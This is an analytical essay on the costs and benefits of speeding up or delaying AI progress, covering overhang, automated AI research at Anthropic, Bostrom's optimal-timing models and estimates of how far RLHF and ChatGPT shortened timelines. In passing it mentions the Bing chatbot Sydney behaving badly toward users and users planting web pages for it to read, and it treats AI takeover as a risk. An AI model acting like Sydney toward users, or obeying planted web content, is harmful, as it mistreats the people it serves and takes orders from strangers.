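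These reasons apply to a ban on a whole field. When one researcher keeps a method secret, investors and staff stay in the field, chip sales continue and there is no law to repeal. Other people could catch up easily, so the historical record is weaker evidence against an overhang in this case. But the jump when they catch up can only be as large as that one method allows.

Someone at AI Impacts also described a more direct test of *g*, in a comment under Conjecture's post. If a technology follows a trend that depends only on time, an early advance has no effect on when later levels arrive, and *g* is 1. If advances come at random and add up, an early advance brings every later level forward by the same amount, and *g* is zero. In data on AI and other technologies, a large advance seemed to have no effect on the percentage rate of progress afterwards, which fits a *g* of zero. The commenter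 called the work "super preliminary", with a small data set and no rigorous statistics, and still guessed that Christiano was right about the direction of the effect. But this evidence doesn't support a *g* as high as a half.

### What if the valuable period has already begun?

Christiano's trade gives up time now for more time later. It gets worse as the present becomes more like the period he wanted to lengthen. Once a year now is worth as much as a year later, *w* is 1, and any acceleration is a loss unless it adds at least as much time later as it removes now.

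One sign that this period has begun would be AI doing much of the research that produces better AI. The best public evidence is METR's November estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Scores on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the faster rise.

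The "twice as fast" estimate is much less certain than it sounds. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but called that number very uncertain too. The index may exaggerate the improvement because it favours tasks that are easy to check. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. Anthropic's staff reported working up to 12 times as fast with the newest internal model, but METR treated this as very weak evidence because the reports came from quick Slack polls and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

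People still direct the research. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, describes AI agents that write code, run experiments and sometimes test their own ideas, while people set the priorities and judge the results. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, October 2026) found no disclosed system that chose its own research agenda or designed its own successor. In the statement ETV Bharat reproduced, McCandlish read METR's report as concluding that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

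Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. A company crosses it, roughly, when its progress is twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but said those models might already have crossed the threshold. Anthropic has since told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic probably already has.

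Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not contribute to its report or see the redacted evidence. She estimated how much faster researchers must be working for overall AI progress to be twice as fast. AI progress comes from training compute as well as better methods, so she assumes that methods must be improving about two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally, and only labour has sped up, then the rate at which methods improve grows with the square root of labour. Labour must therefore have risen about four to nine times. Because researchers make the easier discoveries first, she raises her estimate for today to perhaps ten times.

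In what Cotra calls a naive extrapolation, AI reaches superintelligence within a year if each generation speeds up work on the next. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next 12 months, but Infobae reports that METR had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and had no confidence in this conclusion.

Automated research could also undermine the other half of Christiano's calculation. He expected some time to come back because spending, chip production and training people all take time, however good AI looks. As AI does more of the research, progress depends more on how good AI already is and less on those slower processes. If progress depended only on how good AI already is, reaching next month's level today would bring every later level forward by a month, and *g* would be zero. In Cotra's model, progress also depends on computing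 power for experiments, so a shortage of chips could still give some time back.

A better research tool could do more harm than a one-time advance, because it speeds up all the research that follows. If dangerous systems are 12 months away and a tool makes all the remaining research 10% faster, they arrive in about 11 months. This shortens the period when researchers would have had the most advanced systems to study by about a month.

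If only a tenth of the lost time comes back later, that time would have to be worth ten times as much as time now to make up for the loss. The final months could be worth far more than 2026, keeping *w* above 1, if AI can do most of the safety research by then. But AI systems can already help safety researchers in 2026, which narrows the difference.

### Should a slowdown wait for the final stretch?

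If time is worth more later in AI development, people who can slow AI progress might do best to wait until a slowdown would help most. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof (2026) calls the best moment a critical window, when preparation achieves the most but AI is not yet seriously dangerous. A six-month pause that ends before this window opens may add no time inside it. Chips and methods keep improving during the pause, and if the burst of progress afterwards falls within the window, researchers have slightly less useful time than they would have had without a pause.

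The blogger therefore wants a slowdown to continue through the window, with limits that regulators can tighten or relax as they learn more, because nobody will know exactly when the window opens. But overhang is a problem here too. The longer the limits last, the cheaper it becomes to exceed them, so more companies and countries can do it, and each would gain more by cheating. Extra time inside the window also gives thieves longer to steal dangerous models, so it does harm if nobody uses it to prepare.

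Michael Dickens argues against waiting in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (2026). Human-level AI would be so profitable that companies would fight any pause, and its developers would be under heavy pressure to convince themselves that continuing was safe. Dickens also expects such AI to help capabilities research more than safety research, because capability gains are easier to measure and AI tends to be best at measurable tasks. Secret projects would need fewer people, making them harder for inspectors to find. He gives one important reason waiting might help, which is that the public may demand a pause if AI takes people's jobs. *Stop AI now*, a LessWrong post from 2026, adds that each day of waiting makes companies richer and society more dependent on AI, and that company leaders may be unable to stop at the critical moment even if they want to.

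Waiting for a late month can therefore have lower expected value even if that month is worth more than an early one. If it is worth three times as much but a slowdown is only a quarter as likely then, waiting has three quarters of the expected value of acting now. Some early work is also hard to replace later. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives the example of building a strong AI safety community in China, which would probably take a long time.

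Slowing down now may not rule out slowing down later, either. Zach Stein-Perlman argued in *Slowing AI* (2023) that the two mostly don't compete, because a policy that slows dangerous AI today makes similar policies more likely in future. He made an exception for a leading company, which can give up its lead now or later but not both. If a careful company falls behind too early, less careful ones may build the systems that matter most.

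An individual researcher usually has no such lead to save. Someone who withholds a paper this year can withhold another next year, so the company's reason for waiting doesn't give that person a reason to publish now. They could count the acceleration itself as a benefit only if they believed the paper would slow later progress enough to make up for the time it takes away today.

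## Does delay have costs of its own?

If advanced AI could cure diseases and reverse ageing, then delaying it does harm, because more people die before it arrives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) bases his case against long delays on this point in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could prevent most of these deaths if it does what its makers intend.

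If AI could prevent every death from its first day, getting it a day sooner would save at most 170,000 lives. With 8 billion people alive, raising the chance that AI kills everyone by about 0.002 percentage points would cause as many deaths in expectation. Someone who is very unsure whether alignment research will finish in time might think that each year of research lost adds 5 percentage points to that chance. Each lost day then adds about 0.014 points, more than six times the break-even figure, so they should want the extra day even if they care only about people alive now. Someone who cares only about people alive now but thinks a day of research achieves a tenth as much should want AI sooner.

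### Bostrom's model

Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He leaves the impersonal view, which also counts people who may be born later, for future work. He also sets aside matters he calls arcane, such as the moral status of digital minds.

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition, whereas other writers have compared it to Russian roulette. The patient may die on the operating table but will certainly die without the operation, and may do better to wait for a more skilled surgeon.

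He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that after a successful launch everyone's yearly risk of death would stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 1 in 1,400, so people would live another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives the longer life expectancy when

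(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom told a commenter that it would be misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable" on this basis, since the calculation leaves out so much.

People could also wait for safety research to lower the risk. Let *m*₀ = 1/40 be the yearly death rate before launch, *m*₁ = 1/1,400 the rate afterwards, and *p*₀ the chance that launching today would kill everyone. If research removes a fraction *g* of the remaining risk each year, the risk after *t* years is *p*₀ exp(−*rt*), where *r* = −ln(1 − *g*). The average person can then expect to live

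*E*(*t*) = [1 − exp(−*m*₀*t*)] / *m*₀ + exp(−*m*₀*t*) × [1 − *p*₀ exp(−*rt*)] / *m*₁

more years. The first term counts the years before launch. The second multiplies the chance of living to see the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best wait,

*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or no wait if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less.

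If the starting risk is 50% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, *r* is 0.105, the expression in brackets is 0.5 × 0.130 / 0.0243 = 2.68, and the best wait is 9.4 years. By then the risk has fallen to 18.6%. About 21% of the people alive at the start have died, but average life expectancy is about 910 years, compared with 700 for launching at once.

In this model, the risk at which people should stop waiting is 18.6% at this rate of research, regardless of the initial risk. Above that level, delaying the launch by a day lengthens the average person's expected life, by about 57 days if the risk is 50%. If the risk is 5%, a day's delay shortens it by about 25 days. So even if we ignore future generations, *h*, the harm done by each unit of lost time, can be positive or negative, depending on how dangerous AI is and how quickly research is making it safer.

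### How the best delay changes

The best wait is longest when research is neither very slow nor very fast. With a starting risk of 50%, Bostrom finds it best to launch immediately if research removes only 1% of the remaining risk each year, because waiting reduces the risk too little. If research removes half the remaining risk each year, the best wait is 3.9 years, and if it removes 90%, the best wait is 1.7 years.

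He then adds a 3% yearly discount on future life, a doubling in the quality of life after a successful launch, and diminishing value for each extra year. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it, and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year.

| Assumptions | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 95% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | no wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
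| Future years discounted by 3% | no wait | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 17.4 years |
| Life after launch twice as good | no wait | no wait | 6.7 years | 12.8 years |
| Extra years worth less and less | no wait | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 14.1 years |

Several readers on LessWrong, where Bostrom also posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, thought he had chosen the 1,400 years arbitrarily. In the basic model's worked case, the best wait stays above nine years however long people live after a successful launch, because they still have to survive the launch. This contradicts one reader's claim that a million years would make immediate launch best in all but extreme cases. Lowering the figure changes the best wait more than raising it does. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the best wait would be more than 19 years.

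In a further model, Bostrom separates the time before AGI exists from a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest at the start of that pause, when researchers can study the real system and use it as an assistant. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once AGI is built, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months and 25% for the next year, then more slowly. With a starting risk of 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years.

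If someone could also choose how fast to reach AGI, the best plan in this scenario would be to get there immediately, saving five years, and still pause for 1.3 years before launching. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Rushing is worthwhile at every starting risk he tried except the three highest, 80%, 95% and 99%.

A person who follows the first half of that advice can't control whether the second half is followed. Bostrom writes that nobody has full control over timelines, and that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Dickens expects companies to resist a pause most strongly once they have human-level AI. If they did, a person who had helped bring human-level AI forward would have removed five years of slow safety progress without gaining the fast progress that was supposed to replace it.

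Bostrom also lists ways that pausing, or campaigning for a pause, could backfire. A pause might come too early and discredit later ones, push research towards military projects or less cooperative countries, or become a permanent ban. A commenter replied that many of these are ways a pause could fail, which doesn't show that a successful pause would be harmful. Most of them also require a government or a public campaign, so they are weak reasons for an individual to publish a paper that would shorten timelines.

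### Does the result speak for everyone alive?

Bostrom accepts that the best date differs from person to person, because the old and ill have less time to wait and people with hard lives have less to lose. If people had an average of ten years left to live, the best wait in the worked case would be about four months instead of 9.4 years. With 60 years left, it would be almost 13 years.

Even this understates how long it makes sense for young people to wait, because the formula holds a person's chance of dying constant from year to year. Bostrom expects a 1 in 1,400 annual chance of dying after a successful launch. By his figures, a healthy 20-year-old's chance is already that low, so they lose almost nothing by waiting another year.

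The same simplification shortens the best wait for the population as a whole. A yearly death rate of 1 in 40 would mean 200 million deaths a year, but 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8% of the people alive. Using this lower rate in the worked case raises the best wait to about 20 years and lowers the risk at launch to about 6%. But 0.8% is too low, since people alive today will die at a higher rate as they grow older. On Bostrom's other assumptions, the best wait for the present population is probably between 9.4 and 20 years.

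One commenter said that Bostrom had taken the point of view of a "60+ year old with cancer and no family". Their main complaint was that he never estimates how likely medicine is to extend lives without superintelligence. He does calculate that if medicine cut the death rate to 1 in 1,400 as soon as AGI became available, the best pause in the five-year scenario would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years. But his main results leave this case out because he gives it no probability. In reply to another reader, he said that longevity research had been slow so far and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

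Bostrom thinks there may be good reason to favour the old and ill. Prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for the worst off, should want shorter timelines than his other calculations suggest. He considers and rejects the opposite view, that someone who dies after about 70 has already had a full life. Old people may value extra years less because they are often sick and lonely, but superintelligence might restore their health. He also cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

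The poor gain from an early launch only if the treatments reach them. Another commenter asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would hardly rise above 40, so almost no risk would be worth taking. A different reader pointed out that Bostrom's comparison leaves out futures worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. Including these would make a failed launch worse, so the optimal delay would be longer.

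### Do future generations count?

In a comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that besides long and pleasant lives, existing people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom answered that concern for relatives might lead old people to accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, but might also lead younger people to want AI sooner to save their parents. He doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as a complete account of what matters, but thinks it deserves some weight in a broader one.

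Another commenter argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments also put present citizens far ahead of people who might live in distant ages. The commenter agreed that they do, but said this is very different from being indifferent to extinction as long as everyone now alive can finish their life happily.

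Bostrom's earlier paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003) took the impersonal view. On that view, as Bostrom now summarises it, even very long delays can in theory be best if they lower the risk of extinction. If humanity could last a billion years and each year were equally valuable, delaying superintelligence by ten years would lose at most one hundred-millionth of the total value. If the delay also lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point, it would save a hundredth of the total, a million times as much. The 62 million people who die each year still count, but vastly more people might live later.

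Some people reject this argument because of those numbers. A commenter who favours faster AI development wrote that if more than 10²³ possible future people each carry real weight, the billions alive today count for almost nothing. They called this a "ghastly moral stance" and said they would reject it even if they thought AI was more dangerous. They also admitted that their case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low. Bostrom's model supports this. Ignoring future people removes the strongest reason for very long delays, but people alive today should still want to wait if the risk is 50%.

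Many people hold a view somewhere between these two, and one reader tested such a view by rerunning Bostrom's basic model. If the starting risk is 20% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay for people who care only about themselves is eight months, and they can expect to live another 1,120 years. If they would give up 10% of those years for future generations, they should wait 11 years. The chance of extinction would then fall from about 19% to about 6%, and they could still expect to live another 1,008 years. So even someone who gives future people far less weight than people alive today could want a much longer delay than Bostrom's eight months.

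### Dangers that build up while the world waits

Delay could also lower humanity's chances of survival, because AI isn't the only threat. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, distinguishes state risk from transition risk. State risk, such as the risk of nuclear war or an asteroid strike, comes from being in a vulnerable condition and grows with every year spent in it. Transition risk, which he also calls step risk, comes from going through a dangerous change, such as creating the first superintelligence. A successful transition could end much of the state risk, since an aligned superintelligence could help prevent the other disasters.

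Let *s* be the state risk per year and *p*(*t*) the risk of making the transition after *t* years. The chance of surviving both is

exp(−*st*) × [1 − *p*(*t*)].

Waiting a little longer raises this chance as long as

the yearly fall in *p* > *s* × [1 − *p*(*t*)].

Waiting helps while each year of safety research removes more danger than the year itself adds. If research removes a constant fraction of the remaining risk *p* each year, as in Bostrom's model, the best time to make the transition is when *p* has fallen to *s*/(*s* + *r*), where *r* is the rate at which research reduces the risk and *s* is the rate at which waiting adds danger.

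McAleese estimates state risk using figures from *The Precipice*, by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, at about 1 in 1,000 per century each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. Adding natural disasters and natural pandemics brings the total to about 0.003% a year. McAleese guesses that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers this by about one percentage point. That reduction is about 300 times the state risk added by a year of waiting. The one-point estimate is very uncertain, but waiting would still reduce total risk if it were a hundred times too high.

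Other new technologies are a better reason to hurry. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics, unforeseen dangers and other human-made risks combine to about 8% this century, compared with 10% for AI. An aligned superintelligence could help people through these dangers if it arrived first. At McAleese's rate, an 8% danger in a single year would cancel the benefit of about eight years of alignment research. McAleese suggests slowing the other dangerous technologies so that superintelligence could still arrive before them without being sped up, though he admits this would require a lot of coordination.

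The next table combines the moral and factual assumptions. It assumes that AI risk starts at 50% and that research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The first two rows count only existential catastrophes, and the second spreads the 8% evenly over a century. The other rows count the lives of people already alive.

| What waiting costs | Loss per year | Risk at which to stop waiting | Best wait |
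|---|---|---|---|
| State risk, on McAleese's figures | 0.003% | 0.03% | 71 years |
| State risk and other new technologies | 0.09% | 0.9% | 39 years |
| Deaths at today's rate | 0.8% | 6% | 20 years |
| Deaths at Bostrom's rate | 2.5% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| Death of someone with ten years left | 10% | 48% | 4 months |

The long waits are not realistic forecasts, because research is unlikely to keep removing a tenth of the risk for decades. But moral premises alone change the answer from months to decades, even when the starting risk and rate of research stay the same.

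The yearly state risk could also rise as AI improves. Bostrom worries that systems just short of AGI could spread the ability to make bioweapons or provoke a major war, while clinical trials would slow the medical benefits. Waiting would then do more harm just before superintelligence than it does today. He also cites Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that faster economic growth could improve long-run survival by getting humanity through its most dangerous period sooner. But some of this danger comes from AI itself, so speeding up AI also brings the dangerous period closer.

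### Which country would lead?

A longer wait could also change who controls the most advanced AI. In its January 2026 note, Forethought assumes that American companies would lead if AI research became fully automated by the end of 2027. It considers China about as likely as the United States to lead by 2045, because China may by then make its own advanced chips and be able to expand industrial production faster. People who would trust the United States more with such power therefore have a reason to want AI sooner. Some make a similar argument for keeping a careful company ahead of careless ones.

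Two of the note's authors expect a better future if automation happens in 2035 than in 2027 or 2045, assuming AI doesn't take over. On a scale where 1 is close to the best achievable future, one estimated 0.21 for 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045. The other estimated 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043.

The first author's estimates of the risk of concentrated power help to explain this. They give China a 10% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over every other country in 2027, 30% in 2035 and 50% in 2045. For the United States, the chances are 85%, 55% and 35%. If China dominates, they see about a 50% chance that fewer than 20 people end up controlling almost all the world's resources. If the United States dominates, that chance falls from 22% in 2027 to 10% in 2035 and 7% in 2045, partly because slower progress would make a coup harder. Combining these estimates gives an overall risk of about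 24% in 2027, 21% in 2035 and 27% in 2045. The declining danger of an American coup outweighs China's growing chance of dominance until 2035, but not afterwards.

These estimates exclude AI takeover, which Forethought thinks is less likely on longer timelines. Moving from 2027 to 2035 therefore improves both the value of a future without takeover and the chance of getting one. Moving from 2035 to 2045 roughly halves that value on the first author's figures, so the chance of avoiding takeover would have to almost double to compensate, which is impossible if it is already above about 52%. On the second author's figures, the limit is about 63%. These numbers therefore support the geopolitical case for speed only if AI would otherwise arrive well after 2035. For anyone who expects automated research in 2027 or 2028, they are a reason to want more time. The two authors wrote that if they had made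 the estimates on a different day, they might have found the shortest timelines best.

Forethought also compared different possible worlds rather than estimating what a delay would do in any one of them. It expects progress to be slower on long timelines partly because AI may turn out to be harder to improve, and withholding a paper doesn't make AI harder to improve. A deliberate delay might therefore bring less of the benefit that Forethought sees in longer timelines.

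How a delay affects the American lead over China depends on who slows down. If both countries lose a month, the gap may stay the same, but if only American companies do, China gains a month on them. An engineer whose work stays inside an American company may likewise widen the American lead, but publishing a method that Chinese laboratories can use just as easily shortens timelines without widening that lead.

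## How much can one person or one discovery shorten timelines?

Someone deciding about a job or a paper needs to know how many days it might take off AI timelines, as well as how much harm each lost day does. Few people have published estimates, and those who have mostly call them guesses. The most detailed dispute is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method that Christiano helped develop at OpenAI. According to *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, RLHF has helped people control models but has arguably also sped up the whole field.

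### Christiano's estimate of his own effect

In a footnote added to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* long after its publication, Christiano guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, but not in the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and cut timelines by "a few days". These figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. Both include his part in training early language models as well as his work on RLHF.

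His ranking allows a rough check of this guess, since it implies that between 10 and 99 people had a larger effect than he did. If each of them sped up progress by at least 0.3%, together they account for at least 3% of it if there were 10, or at least about 30% if there were 99. That leaves room for everyone else in the field, so the guess is at least possible.

Christiano had several reasons for expecting a small effect. When he wrote the post, he thought RLHF mattered little to AI companies' revenue, because training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well. He expected it to matter more over time, but he thought it would also become more certain that other people would have developed it anyway. He also thought that safety researchers contribute little to capabilities, because they are a small part of the field, they aren't trying to speed it up, and each extra researcher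 adds less than the one before. He accepted that the details of a case could overturn this.

### What was ChatGPT worth?

OpenAI had released ChatGPT about two months before Christiano's post. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that ChatGPT alone had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities research, because it had started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He credited at least half of that effect to RLHF, which he saw as the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

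Christiano at first found the figure unreasonable. He thought that if Habryka gave similar credit to every other cause, such as the existence of OpenAI or Google's early decisions about language models, the total would far exceed the amount by which AI investment could vary. Habryka then set out his arithmetic. He guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was $200–500 billion and that it varied by about 50% from year to year. He attributed half of this variation, or $50–125 billion, to how well AI products were doing. ChatGPT had to account for 8–20% of that half to be worth $10 billion, which he thought was about right for by far the biggest AI product in years.

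Once Christiano realised how broadly Habryka was counting investment, he was willing to accept $10 billion, an increase of only 2–5%. He also corrected his own objection, because independent effects combine by adding their variances rather than their sizes. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes can each move it by $10 billion, since 100 × 10² = 100².

Another commenter thought Habryka's total was inflated. At $900,000 per new employee, including equipment, a large technology company that invested $50 billion in a year could hire about 55,000 people, when its entire staff might number 100,000 to 200,000. This commenter guessed that the major companies would together invest about $50 billion. In that case, $10 billion would be a fifth of their spending, so either ChatGPT attracted less money than Habryka thought or the money mattered more than Christiano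 thought.

Christiano guessed that raising total investment by 2–5% would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Allowing for ChatGPT's other effects, he thought that not releasing it would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks. He expected much of the $10 billion to go directly into building AGI, and therefore to shorten timelines about three to five times as much as other AI spending. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives 3–10 weeks. Habryka went higher because he saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies, and because he expected the new investment to attract more.

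They also disagreed about what would have happened without ChatGPT. Christiano thought ChatGPT had such an impact because people hadn't noticed how good language models already were, and that they would probably have found out when GPT-4 appeared. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If Christiano is right, ChatGPT brought investors' reaction forward by about that much, and AGI by less, since chips and research don't depend entirely on investors' enthusiasm. A figure near the top of Habryka's range makes sense only if, without ChatGPT, the reaction would have been weaker or come later than GPT-4's release. Christiano saw this as a lasting difference between them, because he tends to explain the history of technology by underlying conditions and Habryka sees more chance in it.

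### How much of that was due to RLHF?

Christiano thought that the chat format, easy public access and people's surprise mattered much more than the training method. He said that comparisons showed only modest differences between text-davinci-002, which OpenAI trained to imitate highly rated answers, and text-davinci-003, which it trained with RLHF. A commenter who had tried text-davinci-002 in small Turing tests found ChatGPT clearly better at conversation. But OpenAI may have changed other things between models, so neither comparison isolates the effect of RLHF.

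Habryka thought the biggest problem with earlier chatbots was that they said controversial things, and that this would have been much harder to prevent without RLHF. Some evidence soon came from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which behaved so badly with users that Habryka called it "economically unviable". Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had simply trained it poorly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that two older models without RLHF did not. Sydney also searched the web, where some users deliberately planted pages for it to find. The case suggests that RLHF helps to prevent bad answers, but it can't show how much of ChatGPT's success depended on that.

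If RLHF was responsible for half of Habryka's 8–16 weeks, it shortened timelines by 4–8 weeks. This doesn't directly contradict Christiano's estimate of a few days, because he was estimating the difference his own involvement made, while Habryka was estimating the effect of the method. Many people contributed to RLHF. Dario Amodei, then Christiano's manager, persuaded him to use real human feedback from the start. Geoffrey Irving built up the team that applied it to language models, and Ryan Lowe led the effort to use it in products. If Christiano had never joined OpenAI, some of these people might have developed RLHF anyway, perhaps a little later.

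### An average researcher and a 400-hour project

Most people considering a job are not among the 100 people who do most to accelerate AI. 80,000 Hours quotes an anonymous adviser who tried to estimate the effect of an ordinary researcher. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would increase the field by 1/6,000. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, a year of that person's work brings advanced AI forward by 1/6,000 of a year, or about an hour and a half. Christiano's 0.3% is about a day for each year of work, 18 times as much.

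Even an hour and a half may be too high, because AI also advances through better chips, experience with products and other things that researchers don't control. A commenter under *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* thought capabilities research accounted for less than 30% of what shortens timelines. This would reduce the average researcher's effect to less than half an hour a year.

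*A BOTEC estimating the effects of an AI capabilities project* is a back-of-the-envelope calculation of the harm done by one small project, a tool to automate part of coding. The engineer building it was aware of the risks from AI but doubted that the project would add much to them. The calculation assumes that the project would take 400 hours and estimates that it would shorten the lives of people now alive by about 17 years in total, by bringing AI forward and so making extinction more likely. That is about 370 hours of life lost for every hour of work.

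The published figure of 17 years is about 0.07 seconds for each of 8 billion people. Other plausible assumptions give a far larger loss. By the 1-in-6,000 method, 400 hours of work brings AI forward by about 18 minutes. Suppose that each year by which AI arrives sooner adds 5 percentage points to the risk of extinction, as in the earlier example of someone very unsure whether alignment research will finish in time, and that people have an average of 40 years left to live. Then the expected loss from those 18 minutes is about 530,000 years of life, some 30,000 times the published figure. Because plausible assumptions give such different results, a calculation of this kind can't show whether a particular project is acceptable.

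Commenters also criticised the estimate for other reasons. One said an analysis that counts only harms will find everything harmful. The author answered that the engineer presumably knew the benefits already, and that none seemed likely to be nearly as large as the harm. Another thought the reasoning too broad, because it would apply to every improvement in computing since engineers began using computers to design chips. The author hadn't shown that this tool would bring dangerous AI closer. An average is a poor guide here, because a tool may speed up research at the leading laboratories if they adopt it but has no effect if nobody uses it.

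The author later noticed a flaw too. If nobody can change the chance that alignment succeeds, bringing AI forward doesn't make extinction more likely. It only makes the outcome arrive sooner, and the author thought people would then gain more from an earlier good outcome than they would lose from an earlier bad one.

### Do small early gains grow?

These estimates could all be far too low if small accelerations compound. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues that they do, because technical progress looks exponential for much of its course, so pushing the curve up slightly at an early stage has large effects later. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who had worked at DeepMind, replied that compounding makes no difference on an exponential curve. He said the way to find out how much a discovery shortens timelines is to estimate how long the rest of the field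 would have taken to make the same amount of progress.

Shah is right about exponential growth. Let *C* be the level of AI ability, *C*₀ its level today and *k* its growth rate, so that

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ exp(*kt*).

AI reaches a threshold *C*\* at time ln(*C*\*/*C*₀)/*k*. A one-off gain of a fraction *ε* multiplies every later level by 1 + *ε*, so AI now reaches the threshold at [ln(*C*\*/*C*₀) − ln(1 + *ε*)]/*k*. The time saved is

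Δ*t* = ln(1 + *ε*)/*k*.

The date of the discovery doesn't appear in the formula. If ability doubles every year, *k* is 0.693, and a 1% gain brings every later threshold forward by about five days, whether it comes ten years before AGI or one month before. The absolute gap between the two curves widens over time, but AI also improves faster, so closing the gap still takes about five days.

Conjecture's writers gave the example of a discovery that attracts $2 billion of investment today. If that investment grows at 20% a year, it is worth much more than $2 billion after ten years. (It comes to $12.4 billion.) Shah asked why they measured progress in dollars, and why the discovery should be worth the same dollar amount whether it comes now or later. Suppose total investment is $100 billion and also grows at 20%. The $2 billion is 2% of the total today and still 2% in ten years, so investment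 stays about 40 days ahead of schedule and compounding doesn't increase that lead. If the $2 billion arrives ten years from now instead, it is only 0.3% of the total and puts investment about six days ahead. An early discovery therefore matters more if its size is fixed in dollars, because it is a larger share of a smaller total.

The graph in the post made the effect look larger than it was. Shah pointed out that the graph's "small" increase equaled the progress everyone else would make in a third to a half of the time left before catastrophe. Conjecture's writers answered that the graph was only meant to illustrate the idea, and that people rarely know at the time how much an apparently small action will matter. The second point is a good reason to be unsure of *ε*, but it doesn't make the same *ε* matter more when it comes early.

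### When the date of a discovery does matter

Another commenter suggested that Conjecture's claim might hold if growth is faster than exponential. Whenever the speed of progress depends only on the current level of AI, a small gain saves approximately

Δ*t* ≈ *ε* / (growth rate when the gain is made).

If the growth rate rises over time, the same percentage gain saves more time when it comes early, because the field would have needed longer to make it. In a simple model, the growth rate is proportional to ability, and ability becomes infinite at a finite date. If that date is *τ* years away, a gain of *ε* brings it forward by *τε*/(1 + *ε*) years, so a 1% gain saves about 1% of the time left. Shah's method still works here, since the discovery saves exactly the time the field would have needed to make the same progress.

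AI progress may instead follow a trend set by outside factors, such as the steady improvement of chips. A discovery then puts AI above the trend, but the advantage fades. If it never fades, progress follows the exponential case, and if it fades at once, the discovery saves no time. The table shows how much time a 1% gain saves in each case. The third row assumes yearly doubling and an advantage that halves every year.

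| How AI progresses | Gain made 10 years before AGI | 1 year before | 1 month before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponentially, doubling every year | 5 days | 5 days | 5 days |
| Faster than exponentially | 36 days | 3.6 days | 7 hours |
| Towards an outside trend, gradually | 7 minutes | 2.6 days | 4.9 days |
| Exactly along an outside trend | none | none | none |

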